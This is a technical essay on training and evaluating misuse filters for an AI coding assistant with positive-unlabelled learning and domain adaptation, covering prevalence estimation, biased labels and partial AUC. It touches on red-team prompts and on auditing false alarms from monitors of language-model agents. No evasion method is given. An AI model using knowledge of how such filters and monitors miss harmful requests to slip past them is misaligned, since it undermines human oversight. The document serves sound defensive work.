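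Even allowing for this difference in measures, the fixes probably do little. On the six datasets that have official test sets, accuracy was about 14 points lower on average when the whole dataset was held out, and the best fix recovered 0.7 points. But the difference does limit what a deployer can conclude from OpenAI's better result. Adversarial training on the coding assistant's unlabelled traffic may well move harmful requests up the ranking, but the old threshold will no longer have a known FPR, and average precision does not show where to set a new one.

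## Learning from known harmful requests and unlabelled traffic

Reweighting and adversarial training both use labelled chat requests. Once investigators or hired attackers have found some harmful requests to the coding assistant itself, a deployer can try training a classifier without the chat data, using positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. This method learns from labelled positives, here the confirmed harmful requests, and unlabelled traffic.

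### Estimating the loss on benign requests

Training usually minimises the risk, which is the classifier's average loss per request:

risk = π × E_P[loss(x, 1)] + (1 − π) × E_N[loss(x, 0)]

E_P is an average over harmful requests, and E_N is an average over benign ones. The loss for the score given to request x is loss(x, 1) if x is harmful and loss(x, 0) if x is benign. We can estimate E_P from the confirmed harmful requests, but we can't estimate E_N directly without benign labels.

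Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, explain how to get round this. Traffic is a blend of the two classes, so the average loss from treating all of it as benign, E_U[loss(x, 0)], is a blend too. Subtracting the harmful requests' share leaves the benign part:

(1 − π) × E_N[loss(x, 0)] = E_U[loss(x, 0)] − π × E_P[loss(x, 0)]

Substituting this into the risk gives the PU risk, which needs only positives, traffic and the prevalence π.

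If the loss counts errors, this is the flag-rate formula again. Suppose a filter flags 1.089% of the coding assistant's traffic and 90% of the confirmed harmful requests, and the prevalence is 0.1%. Harmful requests account for 0.1% × 90%, or 0.09 percentage points, of the flag rate. The other 0.999 points are false alarms from the 99.9% of traffic that is benign, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 1%. PU learning uses a given prevalence to solve for the FPR, whereas Black Box Shift Estimation solves for the prevalence using the FPR from chat.

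The traffic must still contain its full share of harmful requests. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, and reviewers find 600 of these and move them to the labelled set. Only 0.04% of the remaining traffic is then harmful. A filter with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.05% flags about 0.086% of that traffic. Subtracting 0.09 points, which is 90% of the original 0.1%, would give an FPR below zero. Subtracting the correct 0.036 points, which is 90% of 0.04%, gives 0.05%. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) shows that the standard PU risk is biased when labelled requests have been removed from the traffic, and derives a version that subtracts only for the harmful requests still there. Putting the labelled requests back into the traffic sample also works.

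### Why flexible models overfit

The subtraction causes problems when the model can memorise its training data. A large neural network can score the labelled harmful requests extremely high and everything in the traffic sample extremely low, including the harmful requests hidden there. The loss on the traffic is then about zero, but the subtracted term can grow without limit under common losses such as the logistic loss. If the labelled requests have log-odds of harm of 20, the logistic loss for treating one as benign is about 20, so at a prevalence of 0.1% the estimated benign loss is about −0.02. Doubling the log-odds to 40 lowers the estimate to −0.04. The true average loss cannot be negative, so the network is now lowering the estimate without improving the filter.

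Kiryo and colleagues' correction puts a floor under the estimated benign loss:

risk = π × E_P[loss(x, 1)] + max{0, E_U[loss(x, 0)] − π × E_P[loss(x, 0)]}

The floor alone doesn't rule out memorisation, because a network that has memorised everything still achieves a corrected risk of about zero. The training algorithm therefore computes the benign term on each small batch of data and, if the term is too far below zero, adjusts the network to raise it, which undoes some of the overfitting.

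They illustrated this by training a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The network trained with the uncorrected PU risk at first had a lower error on new digits than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits, but it ended up with a higher error. The network trained with the corrected risk finished with the lowest error of the three. However, about half of those digits were even, which was the positive class. When only 0.1% of requests are harmful, a batch of 1,000 contains one harmful request on average, so the check on each batch is very noisy. A filter that flags nothing also has an error rate of only 0.1%, unless the deployer gives missed harmful requests a much larger weight.

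### A random sample and a known prevalence

The PU risk is accurate only if the labelled positives are a random sample of all the harmful requests in the target domain. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) writes this assumption as

P(S = 1∣y = 1, x) = c

where S = 1 means that a request has a label and c is the same for every harmful request. It follows that P(y = 1∣x) = P(S = 1∣x) / c. For example, if reviewers have confirmed a random 10% of harmful requests, and 5% of requests of some kind have a label, then half of the requests of that kind are harmful. In a more realistic model, c becomes a function e(x), the propensity score, because some harmful requests are more likely to get a label than others.

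PU learning also requires the deployer to know or estimate the prevalence, π. Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021) explain in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift* why known positives and unlabelled traffic alone do not determine it. If a million requests appear to include 1,000 harmful ones, the data are equally consistent with 500 harmful requests and 500 benign requests that look just like them. Tuning π does not help either, because setting π = 0 and flagging nothing gives a loss of zero.

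The usual extra assumption is irreducibility, which means that the benign class does not contain a scaled-down copy of the whole harmful class. Under this assumption,

π = the smallest value of (share of traffic in a group) / (share of harmful requests in that group)

over all possible groups of requests. If some group contains 60% of harmful requests and 0.07% of traffic, the prevalence is at most about 0.12%. This upper limit holds even without irreducibility, but the true value may be lower. In a coding assistant, irreducibility holds if there is some kind of harmful request that benign users practically never send. It fails if penetration testers send everything that criminals do. If the testers sent each kind of request half as often as the criminals, the formula would give 0.15% for a true prevalence of 0.1%.

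Estimates can be far off even at much higher prevalences. In *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-Unlabeled Data*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) applied a standard estimator to eight datasets in which 20% of the unlabelled examples were positive. The estimates ranged from 9.6% to 38.2%.

A deployer can learn to rank requests before estimating π, the prevalence of harmful requests. Nakajima and Sugiyama train a model to estimate r(x) = P(x∣y = 1) / P(x), which is how common a request is among harmful requests relative to all traffic. The probability that a request is harmful is π × r(x), so π affects the threshold but not the ranking.

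### Where confirmed harmful requests come from

None of the usual sources provides a random sample. Red-team prompts, which hired attackers write to test a system, do not come from the product's traffic. The attackers may favour elaborate tricks over the crude requests that ordinary criminals send, and they share instructions and habits of wording. A classifier trained to separate their prompts from traffic could learn to recognise the red team's style instead of what makes a request harmful. It would still do well on held-out red-team prompts, so testing on them would not reveal the problem.

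Which harmful requests get reported depends on which users file reports. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* gives customer feedback as a typical violation of the random-sample assumption, because very active customers are more likely to leave it. The bias is probably worse for misuse, because somebody who asks a coding assistant for ransomware has no reason to report their own request. Reports will therefore mostly concern shared accounts or attacks that victims trace back to the product.

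Requests that an earlier filter caught at least come from real traffic, but they include only what that filter could recognise. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 harmful requests are openly malicious and 400 are disguised, and the old filter caught only open ones. If a new filter catches 95% of the open requests and 10% of the disguised ones, its recall measured on the old filter's catches is about 95%, but its true recall is 61%. PU training would make the problem worse, because the disguised requests occur only in the unlabelled traffic and so look benign.

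Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied the reverse problem, in which safe behaviour is the positive class. They wanted to find false alarms raised by monitors that watch language-model agents. The monitor had flagged all the safe examples they were looking for, but none of the safe examples they had labels for. They warn that a classifier trained directly on such data may reproduce the monitor's decisions instead of correcting them.

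The method moves the safe examples' representations towards the boundary between flagged and unflagged behaviour, and reduces the penalty for giving a high safety score to an alarm that may be false. It reached an average precision of 0.644, at least 5.3 percentage points above each of eight other PU methods. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false, so a random ordering would have scored roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The method therefore still left false and genuine alarms substantially mixed.

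A deployer who distrusts all of these sources could try doing without labelled positives. *VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that read both images and text. It finds the directions in which the model's internal representations of prompts vary most, labels the prompts that lie far out along them as malicious, and trains a classifier on those labels. The classifier's AUC was on average 5.39% higher than GPT-5.4's.

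The method relies on the difference between malicious and benign prompts standing out from other variation, which is hard when malicious prompts are rare. If the average malicious prompt lies a distance Δ from the average benign one, the difference adds π(1 − π)Δ² to the variance, or about Δ²/1,000 at a prevalence of 0.1%. In a coding assistant, differences in programming language and prompt length could easily add more. Fang and colleagues tested mixtures with as few as 0.1% malicious prompts, but in one of their three tests the benign prompts came from an image-captioning dataset and the malicious ones from a collection of attacks, so differences between those datasets may explain part of the method's success.

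### Why rarity helps

The simplest approach is to treat all the traffic as benign, as Kramár and colleagues did with random Google traffic when they trained their probes. If harmful requests are rare, this hardly affects the AUC.

Suppose the deployer measures the AUC by counting how often a confirmed harmful request scores higher than a random request from the traffic. With probability 1 − π the traffic request is benign, and the harmful one scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUC. With probability π the traffic request is also harmful, and the comparison is a coin toss. Therefore,

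measured AUC = (1 − π) × true AUC + π/2

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a true AUC of 0.95 is measured as 0.94955, and at 10% it is measured as 0.905. Under the formula, a classifier with a higher true AUC always has a higher measured AUC. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result and concludes that the classifier with the best expected AUC on the contaminated data also has the best true AUC. The deployer does not need to know π, but the positives must be a random sample.

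Sampling error is a bigger concern than the mislabelled traffic. With 100 confirmed harmful requests and an AUC of 0.95, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.03, which is more than 60 times the error from treating all the traffic as benign.

Rarity also makes unlabelled traffic a good substitute for labelled benign requests. Kiryo and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, PU learning has a tighter error bound than ordinary training when

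π/√n_P + 1/√n_U < (1 − π)/√n_N

where n_P, n_U and n_N are the numbers of labelled harmful, unlabelled and labelled benign examples. With 500 confirmed harmful requests, a million unlabelled ones and a prevalence of 0.1%, PU learning has the tighter bound unless the deployer has more than about 900,000 labelled benign requests. The conditions exclude very flexible models, however, and the bound concerns the overall error rate, to which missing every harmful request would add only 0.1 percentage points.

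### What the AUC hides

The full AUC weights every benign request equally, but a filter's threshold lies near the very top of the ranking, where the hidden harmful requests are concentrated. The earlier filter has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.05%, and 64% of the requests it flags are harmful. Treating all the traffic as benign counts these as false positives and raises the measured FPR to 0.14%, nearly three times its true value.

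A partial AUC shows this because it averages recall over only a chosen range of false positive rates (FPRs). In the table below, a perfect filter ranks every harmful request above every benign one, so its true partial AUC is 1 in each row. The prevalence of harmful requests is 0.1%, and the deployer measures the FPR by treating all traffic as benign.

| Range of measured FPR | Measured score of a perfect filter |
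|---|---|
| 0 to 100% (the full AUC) | 0.9995 |
| 0 to 10% | 0.995 |
| 0 to 1% | 0.95 |
| 0 to 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0 to 0.05% | 0.25 |

Treating unlabelled traffic as benign introduces an error whose size depends on how the prevalence of harmful requests compares with the top of the false positive rate (FPR) range. The error is harmless if the range extends to 10%, but it makes a perfect filter look poor at the FPRs a company can tolerate in production.

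Training on the same labels can damage the filter itself. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 requests labelled harmful and 1,000 similar harmful requests that the deployer has labelled benign along with the rest of the traffic. A simple model that cannot distinguish the two groups minimises its loss by scoring each of these requests 0.5, which gives a logistic loss of about 0.69 per request. A more flexible model can reduce that loss to almost zero by memorising details that happen to occur in the mislabelled requests, such as a username or file path. It then classifies those harmful requests as benign, and because clients often repeat themselves, it may also pass the same client's next attempt.

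Xie and colleagues propose a training objective, the reversed partial AUC, to limit this damage. It works much like methods that ignore or down-weight the examples with the highest loss, on the grounds that these are the most likely to be mislabelled. But in a coding assistant, the benign requests with the highest loss include the hard negatives, which cause many of the false alarms. Ignoring them would remove the most useful examples for training the filter.

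### Training for low false positive rates

Kumagai and colleagues' partial-AUC method corrects for the hidden positives instead of ignoring them. It replaces every average over benign requests with the traffic average minus the harmful share, including in the estimate of which scores fall within the chosen FPR range:

FPR = (flag rate − π × recall) / (1 − π)

Each training step draws 50 positives and 1,000 unlabelled examples. It uses this formula to find the scores that correspond to the ends of the FPR range, then adjusts the model so that positives score higher than the benign examples within that range.

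The main experiments used eight standard image and tabular datasets, with 30 to 100 labelled positives and 5,000 unlabelled examples for training. When prevalence was 10% or 20% and the FPR range started at zero, the method was best or statistically tied for best in 31 of 32 comparisons with five alternatives. Kumagai and colleagues attribute the poor results of the non-negative PU risk partly to class imbalance.

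The table compares the method with two others that treat all unlabelled data as negative. One is trained to maximise the full AUC, and the other to maximise the partial AUC. Each score is a true partial AUC, measured on labelled test data.

| Data | Prevalence | FPR range | Full AUC, uncorrected | Partial AUC, uncorrected | Partial AUC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 20% | 0–10% | 0.592 | 0.473 | 0.633 |
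| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 20% | 0–10% | 0.867 | 0.649 | 0.914 |
| RNA sequences (CODRNA) | 20% | 0–10% | 0.719 | 0.495 | 0.716 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 1% | 0–20% | 0.768 | 0.794 | 0.799 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 1% | 0–20% | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| RNA sequences (CODRNA) | 1% | 0–20% | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.882 |

The correction makes almost no difference at a prevalence of 1%, and it made little difference on Mammography, a medical dataset in which 2.3% of cases were positive. Misuse filters may still need it, even though harmful requests are rarer than that, because its effect depends on how the prevalence compares with the FPR range. In the 1% rows, the range extends to 20 times the prevalence, so hidden positives make up a small part of it. A filter that must keep its FPR below 0.05% when 0.1% of requests are harmful is more like the 20% rows, where the prevalence is twice the top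 of the range. In those rows, training on the uncorrected partial AUC did much worse, while the full AUC was a reasonable fallback.

The correction is also hardest to apply at such low rates. Kumagai and colleagues checked the method's internal estimates on labelled data for Fashion-MNIST and CODRNA. When one end of the target range was an FPR of zero, the actual rate late in training was between 2.2% and 5.8%. More labelled positives reduced the error, but a misuse filter would need an error about a hundred times smaller. At an FPR of 0.05%, only about 39% of batches of 1,000 requests contain any false alarms, so the deployer would need far larger batches.

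An error in the assumed prevalence also matters more at low rates. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, the recall is 90% and the true FPR is 0.05%. Assuming a prevalence of 0.05% gives an estimated FPR of 0.095%, and assuming 0.2% gives a negative estimate.

### Correcting for biased positives

If the deployer knew the propensity score e(x), the chance that a harmful request like x gets a label, weighting each labelled request by 1/e(x) would make the labelled set representative of harmful requests. *PUe* (2026) adds normalised versions of these weights to the PU risk, but shows that the estimated propensity scores cannot be entirely unbiased.

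Much of the team behind the partial-AUC method uses extra information to find the weights. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*, assume that each labelled positive comes with a confidence r(x), the probability that such a request is harmful. This could come from the share of reviewers who judged it harmful. They train another classifier to estimate u(x), the probability that a request has a label. Because only harmful requests get labels, e(x) = u(x) / r(x), and the weight is

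w(x) = r(x) / u(x)

Suppose requests for ransomware have a confidence of 0.9 and 9% of them are labelled, so their weight is 10. Disguised requests for help with data theft have a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.6% are labelled, so their weight is 100. To keep training stable, Kumagai and colleagues raise any estimate of u(x) below 1% to 1%, which would reduce the data-theft weight to 60. Estimates for a misuse filter could often fall below 1%. In the earlier example, 2% of security-related requests were harmful, so labelling a tenth of the harmful ones would give a u(x) of only 0.2%.

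Kumagai and colleagues prove that the best possible ranking stays the same as long as higher confidence always corresponds to a higher probability of harm, even if the confidence is not an accurate probability. Consistently overcautious reviewers would therefore leave that ranking unchanged, but reviewers who systematically underrate disguised requests would distort it.

Their main tests used six datasets in which 5% to 20% of examples were positive, with a deliberately biased 10% of the positives labelled (25 to 100 examples). The average AUC was between 0.3 percentage points lower and 1.7 points higher than with a method that maximises AUC on the assumption that the labelled positives are a random sample. The confidence scores came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled examples, which a new product lacks. On two datasets where human annotators provided the confidence scores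 instead, the AUC was 1.8 points higher on one and 0.4 points lower on the other. These gains are small, though a stronger bias in the labels might produce larger ones.

Weighting cannot correct for a kind of harmful request that is never labelled. The method requires e(x) to be above zero for essentially all harmful requests. If an earlier filter is the only source of labels, harmful requests that it always passed do not meet this condition. Labelled examples of these requests must come from somewhere else, such as human review of unflagged traffic or, if the same kind of harm also occurs in chat, the labelled source data.

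## Adding source labels when one class has changed

PU learning on the coding assistant's own requests leaves the chat data unused. A company that moves a filter usually has labelled harmful chat requests, and often a lot of unlabelled chat traffic. Several methods combine such source data with unlabelled traffic from the target domain. They need similar data, but each assumes that something different stays the same across the domains, and that assumption largely determines where the method works.

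Two cases are useful for comparing them. In the new-attack case, the product stays the same but its attackers change. The company trained the coding assistant's filter on last year's traffic, and people now ask for a kind of malware that nobody requested then. Last year's traffic is the source and this month's is the target. In the new-product case, the company moves its chat filter to the coding assistant.

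### If benign requests stay the same

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, let the harmful class change completely as long as benign requests have the same distribution in both domains. Their method needs confirmed harmful requests from the source, unlabelled traffic from both domains and the prevalence in each. It needs no target labels, even if none of the source's attacks recur. The main version has two steps:

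1. Use PU learning on the source's harmful requests and traffic to estimate the probability that each source request is benign. Weighting the source traffic by these probabilities produces a substitute for a labelled benign set.
2. Treat the target traffic as a blend of those benign requests and unknown harmful ones, and train the filter on the difference.

The second step is the PU subtraction with the classes swapped:

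π_T × E_TP[loss(x, 1)] = E_TU[loss(x, 1)] − (1 − π_T) × E_N[loss(x, 1)]

E_TP is an average over the target's harmful requests, E_TU over its traffic and E_N over benign requests. If the loss counts errors, this becomes a formula for recall on attacks that nobody has labelled:

recall = [flag rate − (1 − π_T) × FPR] / π_T

Suppose the filter flags 0.05% of last year's benign requests and 0.14% of this month's traffic, and 0.1% of this month's requests are harmful. The extra 0.09 percentage points must come from harmful requests, so recall is 90%. This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the benign class, though. If the false positive rate has risen to 0.06%, recall is only 80%.

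Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on tasks where the target's positives came from different categories than the source's. They also trained on spam from 2005 and tested on spam from 2007. In each task, about half of the target examples were positive. The table gives error rates.

| Task | Ordinary PU learning | PU learning weighted for covariate shift | Two-step method | Training on labelled target data |
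|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30.9% | 17.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Newsgroup posts | 35.3% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Photographs | 47.5% | 33.1% | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Spam emails | 40.9% | 35.2% | 25.1% | 0.6% |

The negatives stayed the same in the first three tasks, and the two-step method performed fairly close to a classifier trained on labelled target data. In the spam task, the legitimate emails changed too, from mostly Enron emails to mostly emails from a university server. The method still beat the alternatives, but it misclassified a quarter of the emails. It can also do worse than ordinary PU learning when the attacks have not changed. On digits with no shift, its error was 11.6%, compared with 5.5% for ordinary PU learning.

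A one-step version puts the PU estimate of the benign loss directly into the equation, so errors in a first classifier cannot carry over to a second. However, it is harder to optimise, and a two-step version did best in nearly all of the main experiments.

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2024), in *AUC Maximization under Positive Distribution Shift*, make the same assumption but learn a ranking, which removes the need to know the target's prevalence. If a random target request competes with a random benign one, the probability that the target request scores higher is

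π_T × AUC + (1 − π_T)/2

Whatever π_T is, the ranking that maximises this probability also maximises the AUC. The benign requests come from the source traffic, after a correction for the attacks in it. Training therefore maximises

E[f(target request, source request)] − π_S × E[f(target request, known source attack)]

where f is close to 1 if the first request scores well above the second and close to 0 if it scores well below. Without the second term, an attack that was equally common in both periods would rank no higher than an ordinary request. Removing that term lowered the AUC on three of the four main datasets.

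In those experiments, new types of positive appeared in the target domain. Training used ten labelled positives from the source and 5,000 unlabelled examples from each domain. In the source, 10% of examples were positive. Each cell below gives the AUC with adaptation, then the best AUC among four methods that did not use the target data.

| Images | 10% of target positive | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
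| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.723 vs 0.802 | 0.854 vs 0.802 | 0.902 vs 0.802 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.787 vs 0.954 | 0.891 vs 0.955 | 0.960 vs 0.955 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.554 vs 0.518 | 0.660 vs 0.518 | 0.736 vs 0.518 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 0.727 vs 0.751 | 0.825 vs 0.741 | 0.874 vs 0.750 |

Kumagai and colleagues report that their method was best or statistically tied for best in 11 of these 12 settings, but each average covers only eight runs. When 10% of the target data was positive, adaptation lowered the average AUC on three of the four datasets.

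Harmful requests are perhaps a hundred times rarer than that. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the probability above is 0.5005 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for a useless one. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about 2.6 million requests from each domain. The difference is much easier to see at the top of the ranking. In the earlier example, 100,000 benign requests from last year would produce about 50 flags, and 100,000 from this month about 140. The partial-AUC method of Kumagai and colleagues focuses on that part of the ranking, but it does not account for a change of domain.

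Both methods suit the new-attack case, since a product's benign traffic usually changes more slowly than its attacks. Even then, ordinary trends can cause ranking errors. Suppose requests that resemble the new malware rise from 0.01% to 0.03% of traffic, while requests about a newly popular programming framework rise from 0.5% to 2%. The best ranking under this objective orders requests by the ratio of their frequency in the target to their frequency among the source's benign requests. The framework requests therefore rank as more harmful, because they quadrupled while the malware-like requests only tripled.

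The new-product case is much worse because the benign class changes most. Almost all routine coding requests are far more common in the coding assistant than in chat, so ranking requests by relative frequency puts them near the top. Hammoudeh and Lowd's risk estimate fails differently: if the deployer sets π_T to 0.1%, the estimated error rate is zero for a filter that flags any group of requests that makes up 0.1% of coding traffic and never occurs in chat, whether those are ransomware requests or questions about an obscure programming language.

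### If harmful requests stay the same

The opposite assumption is more plausible for a new product: people ask for the same malware in both places, while benign requests differ. Sakai and Shimizu (2019), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation on Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that this case is easy. Since the harmful chat requests already represent the target's harmful class, ordinary PU learning can use them with the coding assistant's traffic:

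risk = π_T × E_SP[loss(x, 1) − loss(x, 0)] + E_TU[loss(x, 0)]

E_SP is an average over the source's harmful requests. The deployer needs those requests, the target's traffic and its prevalence, but no chat traffic.

Sakai and Shimizu tested the assumption on handwritten digits, with even digits as positives and odd ones as negatives. They changed the mix of digits within one class at a time. For example, 0 and 2 made up 10% of the source's positives but 90% of the target's. Half of the examples were positive. The table gives error rates.

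| What changed | PU learning on source data only | PU learning weighted for covariate shift | PU learning with source positives and target traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives only | 33.7% | 31.7% | 47.1% |
| Negatives only | 32.9% | 30.7% | 19.9% |

The method did best by a wide margin when its assumption held, but it was hardly better than guessing, and worse than making no adjustment, when the assumption failed.

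For a misuse filter, the assumption is at best partly true, since the coding assistant's harmful requests involve fewer poisons and more ransomware. Because harmful requests are rare, the resulting error in the estimated FPR is limited. Suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful chat requests but only 50% of harmful coding requests, and its true FPR in the coding assistant is 0.05%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, using the chat recall subtracts too many harmful requests from the flagged total and gives an estimated FPR of 0.01%. That is a serious error for a company that needs a very low FPR, but at this prevalence a wrong recall cannot shift the estimate by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Methods that hold benign requests fixed have no comparable limit on the error when those requests have changed.

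Recall can suffer more, because any kind of harm that never occurred in chat appears only in the unlabelled traffic, where training treats it as benign. A deployer can reduce this problem by giving more weight to chat examples that would be plausible in a coding assistant, such as requests for malware, and by adding any confirmed attacks from the assistant's own traffic.

### If each request keeps the same chance of being harmful

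Sakai and Shimizu's main method assumes covariate shift and weights each source request by its density ratio, w(x). These weights turn the source's harmful class into the target's:

π_S × P_S(x∣y = 1) × w(x) = P(y = 1∣x) × P_T(x) = π_T × P_T(x∣y = 1)

The PU risk for the target is then a weighted average over source data:

risk = π_S × E_SP[w(x) × (loss(x, 1) − loss(x, 0))] + E_SU[w(x) × loss(x, 0)]

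where E_SU is an average over source traffic. The deployer needs harmful requests from the source, traffic from both domains and the source's prevalence. The target's prevalence follows from the weights.

In theory, the last term could instead be a plain average over target traffic, which would be less noisy. Sakai and Shimizu got better results from the weighted source traffic, possibly because errors in the weights then bias both terms in the same direction. Weighting lowered the error on six of seven benchmark datasets, by 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points, and made no difference on the seventh.

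*Positive-unlabeled AUC Maximization under Covariate Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to rankings, without requiring the prevalence of harmful requests in either domain. The method compares each harmful source request with each request from the source traffic, and weights each pair by the product of the two requests' density ratios. Some of the traffic is also harmful, but pairs of harmful requests add only a constant to the objective, because each pair is counted once in each order.

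A second estimate compares the weighted harmful requests directly with target traffic, and training combines both estimates. Kumagai and colleagues alternate between estimating the density ratios and training the classifier, using a shared network for the features, because errors in the ratios would otherwise carry over into the classifier. They report better results than existing methods on six datasets. The method needs a large amount of unlabelled source traffic, as they note in their later paper on biased positives, and a company may not have kept that much.

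Covariate shift fits neither case well. In the new-attack case, attackers may adopt wording that used to be innocent, which changes P(y∣x), or send requests unlike any in last year's data, which reweighting that data can't account for. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's digit tests, the error of Sakai and Shimizu's weighted method rose from 8.6% to 26.8% when the target gained new kinds of positives. In the new-product case, weighting can help with requests that occur in both products and are equally likely to be harmful in each. Exploit code doesn't occur in both, and port scans probably aren't equally likely to be harmful in each.

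A few confirmed harmful requests from the target allow a weaker assumption about how the domains differ. *Importance-weighted Positive-unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) proves that harmful requests and unlabelled traffic from both domains are enough to estimate weights without assuming a particular type of shift. Earlier methods of this kind also needed labelled benign requests from both domains. The method outperformed existing ones on seven datasets. But the classifier still trains on weighted source data, so it presumably cannot learn about requests unlike any in the source, and the few attacks a red team finds may not represent the rest.

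### If the only change is a new kind of request

Open-set label shift is the assumption that every known class looks the same in the target, though its share of traffic may change, and that one new class may appear. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, reduce this to PU learning. For a misuse filter, the known classes would be harmful and benign chat requests, both labelled, and the procedure would be:

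1. Train a classifier on the known classes.
2. Use it to estimate the proportions of the known classes relative to one another in the target.
3. Resample the source to match those proportions.
4. Run PU learning with the resampled source as the labelled class and target traffic as the unlabelled data. Whatever the source cannot account for is the new class.

A simpler approach solves a separate PU problem for each known class and labels whatever remains as new, but the errors accumulate. On images in 100 categories, this approach recognised 99.1% of the new class but classified only 22.6% of the familiar images correctly. The four-step method recognised 63.5% of the new class and classified 67.2% of the familiar images correctly. On newsgroup posts, the four-step method raised overall accuracy from 39.3% without adaptation to 62.2%.

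This reduction guarantees a unique answer by extending the irreducibility condition of PU learning to require that each known class include some inputs that no other class, old or new, produces. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, show that without an extra condition, a new class that seems to make up 2% of traffic could equally make up 11.8%, because a tenth of the traffic that looks familiar could also belong to it.

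Liu and colleagues object that the condition is hard to enforce and fails for many common distributions, including bell curves, which overlap everywhere. They assume instead that the logarithm of the ratio between any two classes' densities is a linear function of chosen features, such as a neural network's internal representation. This allows the classes to overlap, and the method gives confidence intervals for their shares. Its accuracy depends on whether the linear model is right.

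Neither version can determine whether the new class is harmful. In the earlier example, where 2% of requests to the coding assistant ask for exploit code, either version could at best isolate those requests, and only if everything else looked like chat. They would be labelled harmful under Hammoudeh and Lowd's assumption that the benign class has not changed, but benign if the harmful class were assumed fixed instead.

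In a real coding assistant, the "new" class would also include most of the traffic, because ordinary code looks unlike chat, and ransomware requests would be grouped with stack traces. Open-set label shift is better suited to an existing product in which an unfamiliar group of requests appears, but the group would have to be large. In the experiments, the new class made up between 22% and 64% of the data, and the average error in its estimated share ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points across datasets. With errors of that size, the method could not detect a new attack that accounts for 0.01% of requests.

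### Aligning features with few or no target labels

*Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation* (Sonntag, Behrens and Schmidt-Thieme, 2022) addresses a setting that many deployers are in after launch, where they have a fully labelled source, a few labelled positives from the target and unlabelled target data. The method also needs the prevalence of positives in the target. It first trains a network on the sum of three losses: ordinary classification on the source, positive-unlabelled (PU) learning on the target, and a penalty for features that differ between the domains.

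The network then assigns provisional labels to target examples. An example can be labelled positive if its score is above the average for labelled target positives, or negative if its score is below the average for source negatives. The final classifier is trained only on examples that meet these thresholds in at least 20 training rounds, with scores that are always above 0.95 or always below 0.05.

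Sonntag and colleagues tested this method on telling monitors from laptops in pictures of four visual styles, such as clip art and product photographs. With about five labelled target positives, it was 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate than alignment without target labels in all four styles. With only one, it was less accurate in three of the four, by up to 7.3 points, because an unrepresentative example can lead the method to choose the wrong provisional labels.

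The classes in that test were roughly balanced. Suppose instead that a million coding requests include 1,000 harmful ones. If the provisional positives included half of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the benign ones, about two-thirds of the provisional positives would be benign. Unequal prevalence is also a problem for the alignment penalty, as it is for adversarial training.

*Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation with Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Mori, Furukawa and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs fewer labels. It uses labelled positives from the source, but no source negatives or target positives. The two domains can record different features but must have some features in common. In the paper's example, a jewellery store knows who has bought jewellery, and a bank wants to find likely buyers among its own customers. A comparable problem would arise if a company moved a probe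 to a product that runs on a different language model, because the two models' activations would not correspond.

The method trains three networks together. The first translates target features into the source's format, the second selects likely positives from the target data, and the third is trained to distinguish those from the source positives. Selecting likely positives avoids a problem with ordinary feature alignment, which would match an entirely harmful source to mostly benign traffic. The implicit assumption is that harmful requests from the two domains look alike after translation.

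The method's best version reached 72.0% accuracy on newsgroup posts, compared with 68.2% for PU learning on the shared features alone. On credit card defaults, it had the highest AUC when half of the target was positive. When 10% was positive, its AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.71 for a simpler combination of existing techniques. Its accuracy in that case was 72.2%, while predicting that nobody would default would have scored about 90%. Mori and colleagues tuned every method by its accuracy on a validation portion of the target data, which requires labelled negatives that a deployer in this position does not have.

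None of these experiments used requests to a language model. The closest used spam emails and newsgroup posts, but positives made up a large share of that data. The table below matches methods to cases by what each method assumes, because these experiments don't show that any of the methods works at a prevalence of 0.1%.

| Method | Data needed | What stays fixed | Case it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
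| Two-step PU learning (Hammoudeh and Lowd) | Source positives, traffic from both domains, both prevalences | The benign class | New attacks |
| AUC under positive shift (Kumagai and colleagues) | Source positives, traffic from both domains, source prevalence | The benign class | New attacks, if they are common enough |
| PU learning with source positives (Sakai and Shimizu) | Source positives, target traffic, target prevalence | The harmful class | New product, for harms that also occur in the old one |
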